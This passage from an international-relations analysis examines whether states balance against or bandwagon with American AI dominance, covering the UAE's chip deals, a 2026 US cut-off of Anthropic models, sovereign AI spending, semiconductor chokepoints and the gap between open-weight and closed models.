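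Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. But France, Spain and the Dutch Republic fought Britain during the American War of Independence, and in 1780 Russia organised Denmark and other neutral states to resist British searches of their ships. Interference with Russian and Danish trade was enough to bring the two states together, even though Britain's navy did not threaten to occupy either.

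The contrast may exaggerate how willingly states accept a leading sea power. Many allied with Britain to oppose the leading land power, which they feared, as Austria and Prussia did when they took British money to fight Napoleon. Other theories also fit the pattern. States may accept a leading sea power because they profit from trade, as Schweller would argue, or because they have no hope of building a rival fleet, as Fiammenghi would. The statistics can't easily separate these motives.

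An American AI leader would look more like a leading sea power, unless AI also allowed it to defeat large armies or disable nuclear forces. But a navy could only blockade a port, while an AI supplier may also run systems inside the customer's tax office. The same lead would alarm India, Japan and Vietnam much sooner if China held it, because China is their neighbour.

### The coalition that did not form after 1991

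The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without a rival of comparable strength, a condition scholars call unipolarity. Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise to counter the United States. Layne later wrote that these forecasts "were wrong".

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was durable and peaceful. The United States led in economic, military and technological strength at once, which no earlier leader in modern times had done. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, calculated that the United States would soon spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, while using only about 3.5 percent of its national income.

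Wohlforth doubted that alliances could close the gap between the United States and other states, because several states can't combine their power as efficiently as one state uses its own. Past coalitions formed against powers on the Eurasian continent, such as France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whereas the United States lies behind two oceans. A state that armed heavily enough to challenge it would first frighten its own neighbours, who might then turn to Washington for help. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

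Part of this argument is true by definition. Wohlforth calls a system unipolar only if a counterbalance is impossible, so a successful coalition would show that the system had not been unipolar. Fiammenghi warns against similar reasoning about his own upper threshold. The testable claim is that a lead as large as America's in the 1990s is enough to prevent a counterbalance.

Robert Pape and T. V. Paul answered in 2005 that other states were resisting by milder means, which they called soft balancing. Soft balancing uses diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to make the leader's policies slower or more expensive, whereas hard balancing relies on weapons and military alliances. Their main example was resistance to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia helped deny the United States UN Security Council approval, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American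 troops invade from its territory. Pape also thought that states might form trading blocs that excluded the United States, and that soft balancing could prepare the way for hard balancing.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that these episodes had more ordinary causes. Russia sold arms to China and nuclear technology to Iran because its industries badly needed customers. German voters opposed the Iraq war, and the chancellor faced an election in September 2002. The European Union wanted its own troops partly for crises that Washington might prefer to avoid. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, quoted by Kaufman and colleagues, found what others called soft balancing to be "identical to traditional diplomatic friction".

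Lieber and Alexander explained the missing coalition differently from Wohlforth. They thought Europe had the wealth to build much stronger forces but felt no need to, because American policy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups. Europe's falling military budgets after the Cold War favour their explanation, because states that feared the United States but could not match it might still have paid for enough strength to deter it. If most states were unafraid, the years after 1991 are weak evidence of how they would treat a leader that was both overwhelmingly powerful and frightening.

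Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) objects that states may have tried to balance even if no new great powers have emerged. He also proposes the idea of economic prebalancing, in which a state puts off a military build-up until it has narrowed the economic and technological gap. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because nearly every government wants growth and better technology anyway. A national AI programme, for example, could be prebalancing against the United States or just industrial policy.

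Wohlforth's claim that a world with one great power is peaceful has held up less well than his claim that it is durable. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that weak states that quarrel with the only great power have no other great power to protect them, which gives them a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons. North Korea first tested one in 2006. A very large lead may therefore discourage coalitions but still leave isolated states looking for ways to resist alone.

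Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and found strong evidence that a balance is not the normal condition of world politics. He would drop the labels "hard" and "soft", and would study whether states try to balance separately from whether a balance results. In a Duck of Minerva blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he allows that a weak version of the theory might survive, in which states still compete over relative power but don't necessarily succeed in balancing the leader. The Chinese case fits that version well.

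### After China's rise

Scholars now disagree about how many great powers there are. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States was still the only power of its rank, though less dominant than before. Motin counts three, adding China and Russia. In a 2026 book, Schweller sees two unequal ones and compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1970. The gap in military spending has shrunk. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States spent about three times as much as China in 2024, a far smaller lead than Brooks and Wohlforth described in 2002.

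Layne suggested in 2006 that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling his forecast. If so, a balance is returning mainly through one country's growth rather than through a coalition. China and Russia declared a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022 but did not promise to defend each other. Most rich states remain American allies. NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, but they did so because of Russia and at Washington's urging. American primacy seems to have delayed balancing by China for decades, while allies that felt safe seem to have had no reason to balance.

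The delay might have lasted longer if the United States had tried harder to hold China back. China grew rich partly by selling to Americans and learning from their companies. The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang, who studied imperial China's periods of dominance, concluded in 2021 that such a lead lasts only if the leader can sustain its advantage and challengers can't grow without provoking a military response. American restrictions on AI chips are meant to slow a challenger without force. They could prolong the American lead, but they also give China a stronger reason to replace American suppliers.

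### Growth without precedent

Earlier leaders gained on their rivals slowly. Qin took a century from its first reforms to control half the territory in its system. The United States took 33 years, from 1880 to 1913, to raise its manufacturing output about 3.7-fold relative to Britain's. If the leader's computing power tripled each year while everyone else's doubled, it would make the same relative gain in just over three years.

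The race may be less unequal than that. Much of the recent growth in computing power is worldwide, and shared growth does not change relative strength. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply that the holdings of the five big American companies grew by about a fifth a year relative to everyone else's in 2024 and 2025, partly because other American owners lost share. At that pace, a 3.7-fold gain would take about seven years, which is still far faster than the American rise over Britain.

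Coalitions take time to organise even when their members agree about the danger. The Western allies signed the treaty that created NATO in 1949, four years after the Second World War. No past coalition faced a leader extending its lead as fast as some AI forecasts assume, so history cannot show whether governments in that position would act early out of fear or give up.

The record also doesn't show how quickly a lead in computing becomes power that other states must fear. The United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing but still did not have a larger navy by 1910. If AI takes as long to change the military balance, governments will have years to respond after the lead in computing becomes obvious.

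## What states that depend on American AI have done so far

Some governments have started to respond to the American lead. Their choices are recent and mostly reversible, but they are the only direct evidence of how states behave when the leader's main advantage is AI.

### What would count as joining or resisting

An old ally that buys American AI has not thereby bandwagoned. Japan has been allied with the United States since the early 1950s and has bought American computers for most of that time, so a Japanese ministry that subscribes to an American model has not changed its alignment. Evidence of bandwagoning would have to be something new that the government could have refused to do:

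- It makes concessions to Washington, for example on taxes, regulation or investment, in return for access to AI.
- It drops Chinese suppliers that it had been content to use.
- It abandons alternatives, for example by cancelling a national model or cloud project.

Some spending would suggest the opposite, such as money for substitutes that would keep working if American supply stopped, or for a joint programme with other dependent states.

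These signs are hard to interpret without knowing a government's motive. A country that removes Huawei equipment because it fears Chinese spying is balancing against China in Walt's sense. One that repeals a digital tax to avoid tariffs is responding to its dependence on American customers, which it would have even if it used no American AI. A country that builds a national data centre with Nvidia chips may no longer need an American cloud company, but it still needs American chips. A hedging government would also show signs of both joining and opposing the United States, so the trend in its spending over several years is more informative than any single contract.

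### What the United Arab Emirates gave up and received

The clearest case so far is the United Arab Emirates, which changed suppliers to get American AI. It had resisted similar pressure in 2021, when it suspended talks on a $23 billion arms purchase that included F-35 fighters, partly because it disliked American conditions meant to guard against Chinese spying. Washington also wanted Huawei equipment removed from Emirati phone networks.

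Advanced chips were a stronger inducement. In December 2023 the head of G42, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI company, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides." Two months later G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Another Abu Dhabi fund reportedly took over some of those investments, so the UAE may have given up less than G42 did. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

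When President Trump visited the UAE in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it would host, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from leaking to third countries. A preliminary arrangement would have let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would have gone to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

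The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports that doubts about the project arose within weeks. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year it would have received under the preliminary arrangement. G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements. The limit lets Washington review the UAE's conduct again before approving more.

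The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42's subsidiary Khazna is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the whole cluster within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). By that December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site (The National, 2025). In April 2026, the partners still expected the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter, according to AI in Arabia's *Stargate UAE Clears First Construction Milestone* (2026). That would be a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus, so most of what the UAE bargained for was still unbuilt. G42 has looked mainly to American companies for the rest of the campus, and its negotiating partners included Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

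Hosting American computing has also carried physical risk. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE.

The Emirati agreements come close to what Schweller meant by bandwagoning for profit. The UAE dropped Chinese hardware and sold Chinese investments in return for a reward, and nobody was threatening to attack it if it refused. But it has kept its other ties with China, which remains its largest trading partner. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an open reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE therefore gave up Chinese technology in chips, where the United States controls the supply, but kept using Chinese models, which anyone can download.

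Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* ranks the UAE as "partially sovereign", ahead of the European Union and Britain. That ranking seems high for a country whose largest AI project depends on American licences and mostly American operators.

### How the cut-off of June 2026 unfolded

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Project Glasswing, as the programme was called, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

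The Financial Times named fourteen of the countries, including Canada, Japan, India and seven members of the European Union, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The UAE was not among those named, despite its concessions to get chips, but the list was incomplete. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

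On June 9 Anthropic released two successors with the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of it.

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The government sent a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

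The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

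Two weeks later the government began to relax its position, starting with American users. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that officials had approved each of the roughly 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to this becoming the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them", among others.

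The US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power, in exchange for a smoother relationship. The government later also lifted its restriction on GPT-5.6.

### What the episode revealed about American intentions

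Washington's reason for the cut-off was a security concern, and it did not use the cut-off to extract anything from foreign governments. Anthropic disputed the concern, and its tests found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. American customers also lost access. A government judging American intentions, as Walt expects governments to do, would have seen little sign of hostility toward allies, but also no sign that anyone in Washington had considered them.

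The practical damage was small. Fable had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt an essential service around it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. According to Anthropic, the order did not cover Mythos Preview, the version it had offered to the fifteen countries. The precedent was more serious. Woodward and Rogoyski, two British academics, stress that allied government users had no warning and no contractual remedy.

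Later events were less reassuring for allies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private releases.

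The administration reportedly settled a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Because the rules remain secret, dependent states planning for the next cut-off do not know what would trigger it.

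### Why cloud customers lost access too

Many companies and ministries use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, which lets them keep their data and billing with an existing supplier. Using Bedrock did not protect their access in June. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the directive. Amazon's notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), applied to "all users in all regions".

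The customer's contract was with Amazon, but Amazon could offer the model only while Anthropic was free to supply it. So a German company that had chosen a data centre in Frankfurt would have lost Fable at the same time as a company in Virginia. It might also have waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers to regain access, because Anthropic restored its own services first and promised only to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

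A customer could have reduced this risk by using Bedrock to switch to another company's model. But if that model was also American, the US government could order its withdrawal too. Having several American suppliers protects a customer against a commercial dispute much better than against an export control.

### What Canada, the European Union, Japan and Britain have paid for

The four states' spending on independence from American AI has not matched their statements about it. The middle column of the table lists a concession only if the government has acted on it or signed an agreement.

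| | Public money for substitutes | Contracts and concessions that favour the United States | Statements and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$2 billion computing strategy (2024); C$926 million more for public AI computing (2025 budget) | Abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025 | AI declaration and technology alliance with Germany (2026) |
| European Union | Up to €10 billion planned for AI "gigafactories"; €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services | Trade framework with Washington (2025) | Plan for Europe to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips |
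| Japan | About ¥1.23 trillion for chips and AI in the 2026 budget | $550 billion investment agreement (2025) | Calls for more domestic AI |
| Britain | Up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit; £100 million to buy British AI hardware | £400 million defence contract for Google's cloud | "Manchester Compact" (2026) |

Public funding for substitutes for American AI totals somewhat over $20 billion, much of it spread over several years. That is about 3 percent of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026 alone. Including private investment would raise the total, but public money is better evidence of what governments have decided.

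Nearly all of this money predates June 2026, so the shutdown cannot have caused it. Canada, for example, announced most of its computing strategy in 2024. If the shutdown had frightened governments, they should have signed new contracts afterwards. The clearest example is France, which cited the Anthropic episode when it announced that it would replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. But France had already been moving officials off American messaging and video services, so the shutdown probably strengthened an existing policy. Palantir is also easier to replace than Anthropic because it does not build frontier models.

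Canadian leaders also voiced alarm about the export ban, but their country's effort to build an alternative shows how hard it is to remove American companies from the supply chain. In 2024 the government offered Cohere, Canada's leading model developer, up to C$240 million for computing power. Cohere planned to use a new data centre in Ontario that would run on American chips and be operated by CoreWeave, an American company.

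Canada's most visible concession had little to do with AI. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, which would have fallen mainly on American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The United States was buying about three-quarters of Canada's exports, so Hirschman's theory explains the decision well without reference to AI.

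The European Union promised to buy $40 billion of American chips in a joint statement of intentions. This is a smaller concession than it looks, because the Commission cannot make private companies buy chips, and they would probably have bought many of them anyway. The EU also said it would adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", which could constrain its later dealings with China. But the EU did not defer to the United States on everything. Two weeks later, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, despite Trump's threats to retaliate.

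In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the rules in the EU's AI Act. The US government had criticised the law, but so had many European companies. To attribute the delay to American pressure, we would need evidence that the Commission would otherwise have kept to its timetable.

Japan has spent the most public money for its size among the four, and it also has the deepest ties to the United States. In April 2026 it approved about $4 billion more for Rapidus, a new manufacturer of advanced chips. Rapidus could eventually reduce Japan's reliance on Taiwan, but it is developing its production process with the American company IBM. Under the $550 billion agreement, the American president chooses the projects, and the United States can raise tariffs if Japan fails to fund them. One of the first projects was a huge gas-fired power plant in Ohio, largely to supply data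 centres. Japan is helping to pay for the American lead, though it made the agreement to get lower tariffs on its cars and other exports.

Britain's experience shows that special access may not help much in an emergency. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, a service American developers value, but British users lost the model on the same evening as everyone else. Britain had also built much of its AI policy on American investment. In September 2025 it signed a Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, but Washington suspended work on it within three months because of disputes over matters such as food standards and Britain's digital services tax.

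Britain's main initiative since June is diplomatic. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no members or budget yet. It concerns the technology, and Washington could join, so it is not an attempt to balance against the United States. It could still constrain American companies more than others, since they have the most advanced models to inspect.

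### What American-led groups ask of their members

Pax Silica is the most important of the groups through which Washington organises its technology partners. Japan and Britain signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the UAE signed a month later. Members agree to reduce "excessive dependencies" in their supply chains, to invest together in areas from minerals to AI models, and to protect sensitive technology from access or control by countries of concern. The declaration is not a treaty and does not require members to buy American models. It is clearly aimed at China, although it does not name it.

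Joining on these terms is weak evidence of bandwagoning. Japan has worried about relying on Chinese minerals since China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, and it would have reasons to sign even if it had its own frontier models. If Washington sent the State Department's draft warning against rival projects, and a government gave up a joint programme to stay in Pax Silica, that would be stronger evidence, because the government would be abandoning an alternative at Washington's request.

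The United States also has a programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, to export American AI in complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. A package is convenient for a government with few engineers, but it is harder to switch away from because the buyer cannot easily replace one part while keeping the others.

### Sovereign AI that deepens dependence

Much of the money that governments spend to become independent of American AI companies goes to those same companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as "sovereign AI". By June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries, and OpenAI had 18 national programmes. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or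 14 percent of its revenue.

The products give buyers some control. Buyers can keep citizens' data inside the country and give local developers computing power they could not otherwise get. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often rearrange a country's dependence instead of ending it. A government that builds on Nvidia's software would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to another chipmaker, and the most likely replacements, AMD and Intel, are also American. OpenAI lets partner countries adapt its models to local languages, but not inspect or modify the underlying systems.

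The cloud products vary the most in how well they would withstand an American order. In the simplest kind, the American company still owns and runs everything, but the customer gets extra controls such as its own encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues see this as an implicit admission that American law still applies to those services. A court case would also take much longer than the few hours Anthropic had in June.

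In another arrangement, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. France has two such companies. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. Local operation should make it much harder for American authorities to demand French data. It does less to guarantee supply, because the French operators still need software updates and new equipment from the United States.

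The strongest protection comes from disconnected clouds, which run on the customer's own premises without a link to the supplier's global network. If such a cloud held a copy of a model, nobody could switch the model off remotely the way Anthropic switched off Fable. But the copy would become outdated, and some analysts doubt that existing systems are as isolated as their sellers claim. These clouds are mostly for defence and intelligence agencies, so a tax office or hospital would probably not have one.

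Buying from smaller companies only partly reduces dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most non-American "sovereign" products are also built on foreign technology. They regard this as diversification, which can be sensible if it gives the buyer more choices. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, based on a workshop held five days after the shutdown, similarly finds that countries seeking AI sovereignty mainly want to manage their dependence. On that view, a government that buys a French-run Google cloud may be getting roughly what it wanted.

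American companies can also withdraw from these arrangements for their own reasons. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, a data centre project that Britain had presented as part of its sovereign AI plans, without any government ordering it to.

### How far this amounts to bandwagoning

Only the UAE has clearly moved toward the United States for AI. It made concessions and dropped Chinese suppliers, although it has kept Chinese open-weight models as an alternative. The UAE is unusual in having plenty of money and energy, a small population, and rulers who can redirect its largest technology company within months, so few other governments could offer Washington the same bargain.

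Canada, the European Union, Japan and Britain have all made concessions to the United States, but mostly under the threat of tariffs. Their treatment of Chinese suppliers is weak evidence that dependence on American AI has influenced them, since Japan, Britain and Canada had acted against Huawei in their 5G networks before ChatGPT existed. None of the four has cancelled a major national AI programme to please Washington. They continue to buy American models while paying for partial substitutes, which usually run on American chips. So far this is a low-cost hedge, and it would leave them badly exposed if the United States withheld chips for several years.

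Dependent states have done least through joint programmes. Canada and Germany have signed a declaration of intent, and the EU's members share some funding, but no group of dependent states has committed enough money to limit the leader. Walt could say this is because the four do not feel threatened, and Fiammenghi could say it is because they see no chance of catching up. Their spending fits both explanations, so it does not show which is right.

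Cloud contract renewals should provide better evidence. If ministries that now use American suppliers switch to others even when those cost more or perform somewhat worse, the alarm of June 2026 will have had a lasting effect. If they renew on longer terms and let their backup projects lapse, their governments will be moving from hedging to bandwagoning, whatever ministers say about sovereignty.

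The UAE's next large request for chips will show how far it has committed itself to the United States. Washington might demand that it also stop using Chinese models or remove Huawei from its phone networks. Agreeing would be strong evidence of bandwagoning, because the UAE refused a similar demand when Washington offered fighter jets in return. If it bought Chinese chips instead, its earlier concessions would look more like a temporary bargain.

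A cut-off aimed at one country during a dispute about something else, such as a tax or a territory, would be the most informative event. In June everyone lost access together and nobody had to choose a side. If Washington suspended Denmark's access to frontier models in a quarrel over Greenland, for example, other European governments would have to decide whether to risk their own supply by helping. If they shared computing power and refused to negotiate separately, they would be balancing against the United States, even if they avoided the word. If they stayed silent while Denmark gave way, dependence would have prevented a coalition among states that had both a grievance and the means to act on it.

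## Whether a counter-coalition would have anything to build on

European governments that backed Denmark in such a quarrel would need something to bargain with, and an alternative to American AI for running their services if the bargaining failed. They could withhold goods that American AI companies need, turn to Chinese models, or build a frontier model together.

### Machines, chips and memory

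TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, prints the finest circuit patterns on Nvidia's chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest.

An AI chip needs all of these inputs, so the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could each in principle stop the American stock of chips from growing, but none could switch off the chips already running. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long companies have taken to build similar machines and factories.

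| What a state withholds | Effect on American AI | How soon | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Chip factories stop expanding, and installed machines slowly fail without servicing | A year or more for expansion, months for servicing | Perhaps a decade |
| Taiwanese chip manufacture | Most new AI chips stop arriving | Weeks to months | Several years |
| South Korean memory | Most new AI chips lack memory | A few months, as stocks run out | Two to four years |

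Suppose, with invented figures, that factories would supply American companies with 100 units of computing power this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after. If the Dutch stopped selling machines, output might still reach 200 with those already delivered, then stay there. American companies would get 500 units over three years instead of 700. A Korean embargo on memory would do most of its damage at once. If American companies had two months' stock and Micron could then cover a fifth of their needs, they would get about 33 units in the first year instead of 100. Stocks may be smaller, since Woodward and Rogoyski report shortages of the memory that AI chips use.

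Taiwan and South Korea could therefore hurt the United States fastest, but they also depend on it most for their defence. Taiwan needs American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter China, and South Korea hosts American troops to deter North Korea. Their chipmakers also rely on equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which Washington could order to stop sending spare parts and engineers. In March 2025 TSMC promised to raise its investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and the more chips it makes there, the less Taiwan could withhold.

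The Netherlands faces less danger, but its embargo would be slow and hard to target at American companies. Most of the ASML machines that serve American AI companies are in Taiwan and South Korea. To hurt Nvidia, the Dutch would have to stop supplying TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, which would harm countries they would want as partners. ASML also makes parts of the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and it could not finish those machines if Washington blocked the export of the parts.

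ASML's position is secure for now. It shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in 2019. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that there are limits to how far China could copy such a machine.

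### A coalition to keep selling

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. This account of the Dutch response comes from Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cites Bloomberg and Reuters.

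This is the closest thing so far to a coalition around a chokepoint, but its purpose is to let ASML keep selling. China should account for about 20 percent of the company's sales this year, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). It is much easier for governments to defend a company's revenue together than to agree to an embargo that would reduce it.

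An embargo also gives customers a reason to find substitutes, so a Dutch or Korean one might work only once. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Liu (2026) gives a precedent in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers.

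China has shown that such pressure can work on Washington. It announced broad export controls on rare earths in October 2025, and within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which each suspended some of its restrictions. But China doesn't rely on American protection, and it was prepared for retaliation.

According to guywj's summary, Judith Dada proposes pooling ASML's machines, Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent. Pooling would help mainly by forcing Washington to retaliate against several countries at once. It would add little to the damage from withholding supplies, because a shortage of memory alone would stop most production. Each member would still prefer that another country's companies lose the sales.

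Leicht would use such threats only to protect a joint project's chip supply. He thinks Americans might tolerate a project they expected to fail if stopping it would endanger their own supply chain. But in the 80,000 Hours interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), he warned that Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, and that no clever AI policy would prevent this.

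### How far behind the downloadable models are

A state that lost access to American models could still download Chinese ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on December 3, 2026, by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each one's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so even a state that avoided Chinese technology could download a model as capable as the best closed model of about six months earlier.

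The lag has not shrunk steadily. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on the same day for which Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin did not trust the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

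Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Closed models have doubled that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Open models have improved faster, doubling every 3.9 months. They would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued, though Dborin's example is a good reason for doubt.

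The gap matters more for some tasks than others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that when evaluators asked models to turn 41 recent software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, while the best closed models averaged twenty such results. A tax office could probably manage with Kimi K3, but a cyber-defence agency might be badly outmatched.

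These comparisons use public models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

### Who controls the chips that run them

A country that runs Chinese models still needs American chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. One copy therefore needs at least five of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte chips, and in practice a server with eight. If each server could handle 200 officials at once, a government with 100,000 simultaneous users would need 4,000 chips. Many governments could afford to buy these before a crisis, and Washington could not switch them off remotely, but supplying a whole economy would take far more chips.

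China has few chips to export, since Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Even Chinese developers have preferred American chips for the hardest work. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025), DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after failed attempts on Huawei's chips, and used Huawei's mainly to run finished models. Huawei's chips have probably improved since then, but a country that needed hundreds of thousands of them would have to compete for them with China's own developers.

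Some users also reach open models through American companies that host them. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. These hosts could cut off customers on the US government's orders, even if the model those customers use is Chinese.

### What China's export controls would restrict

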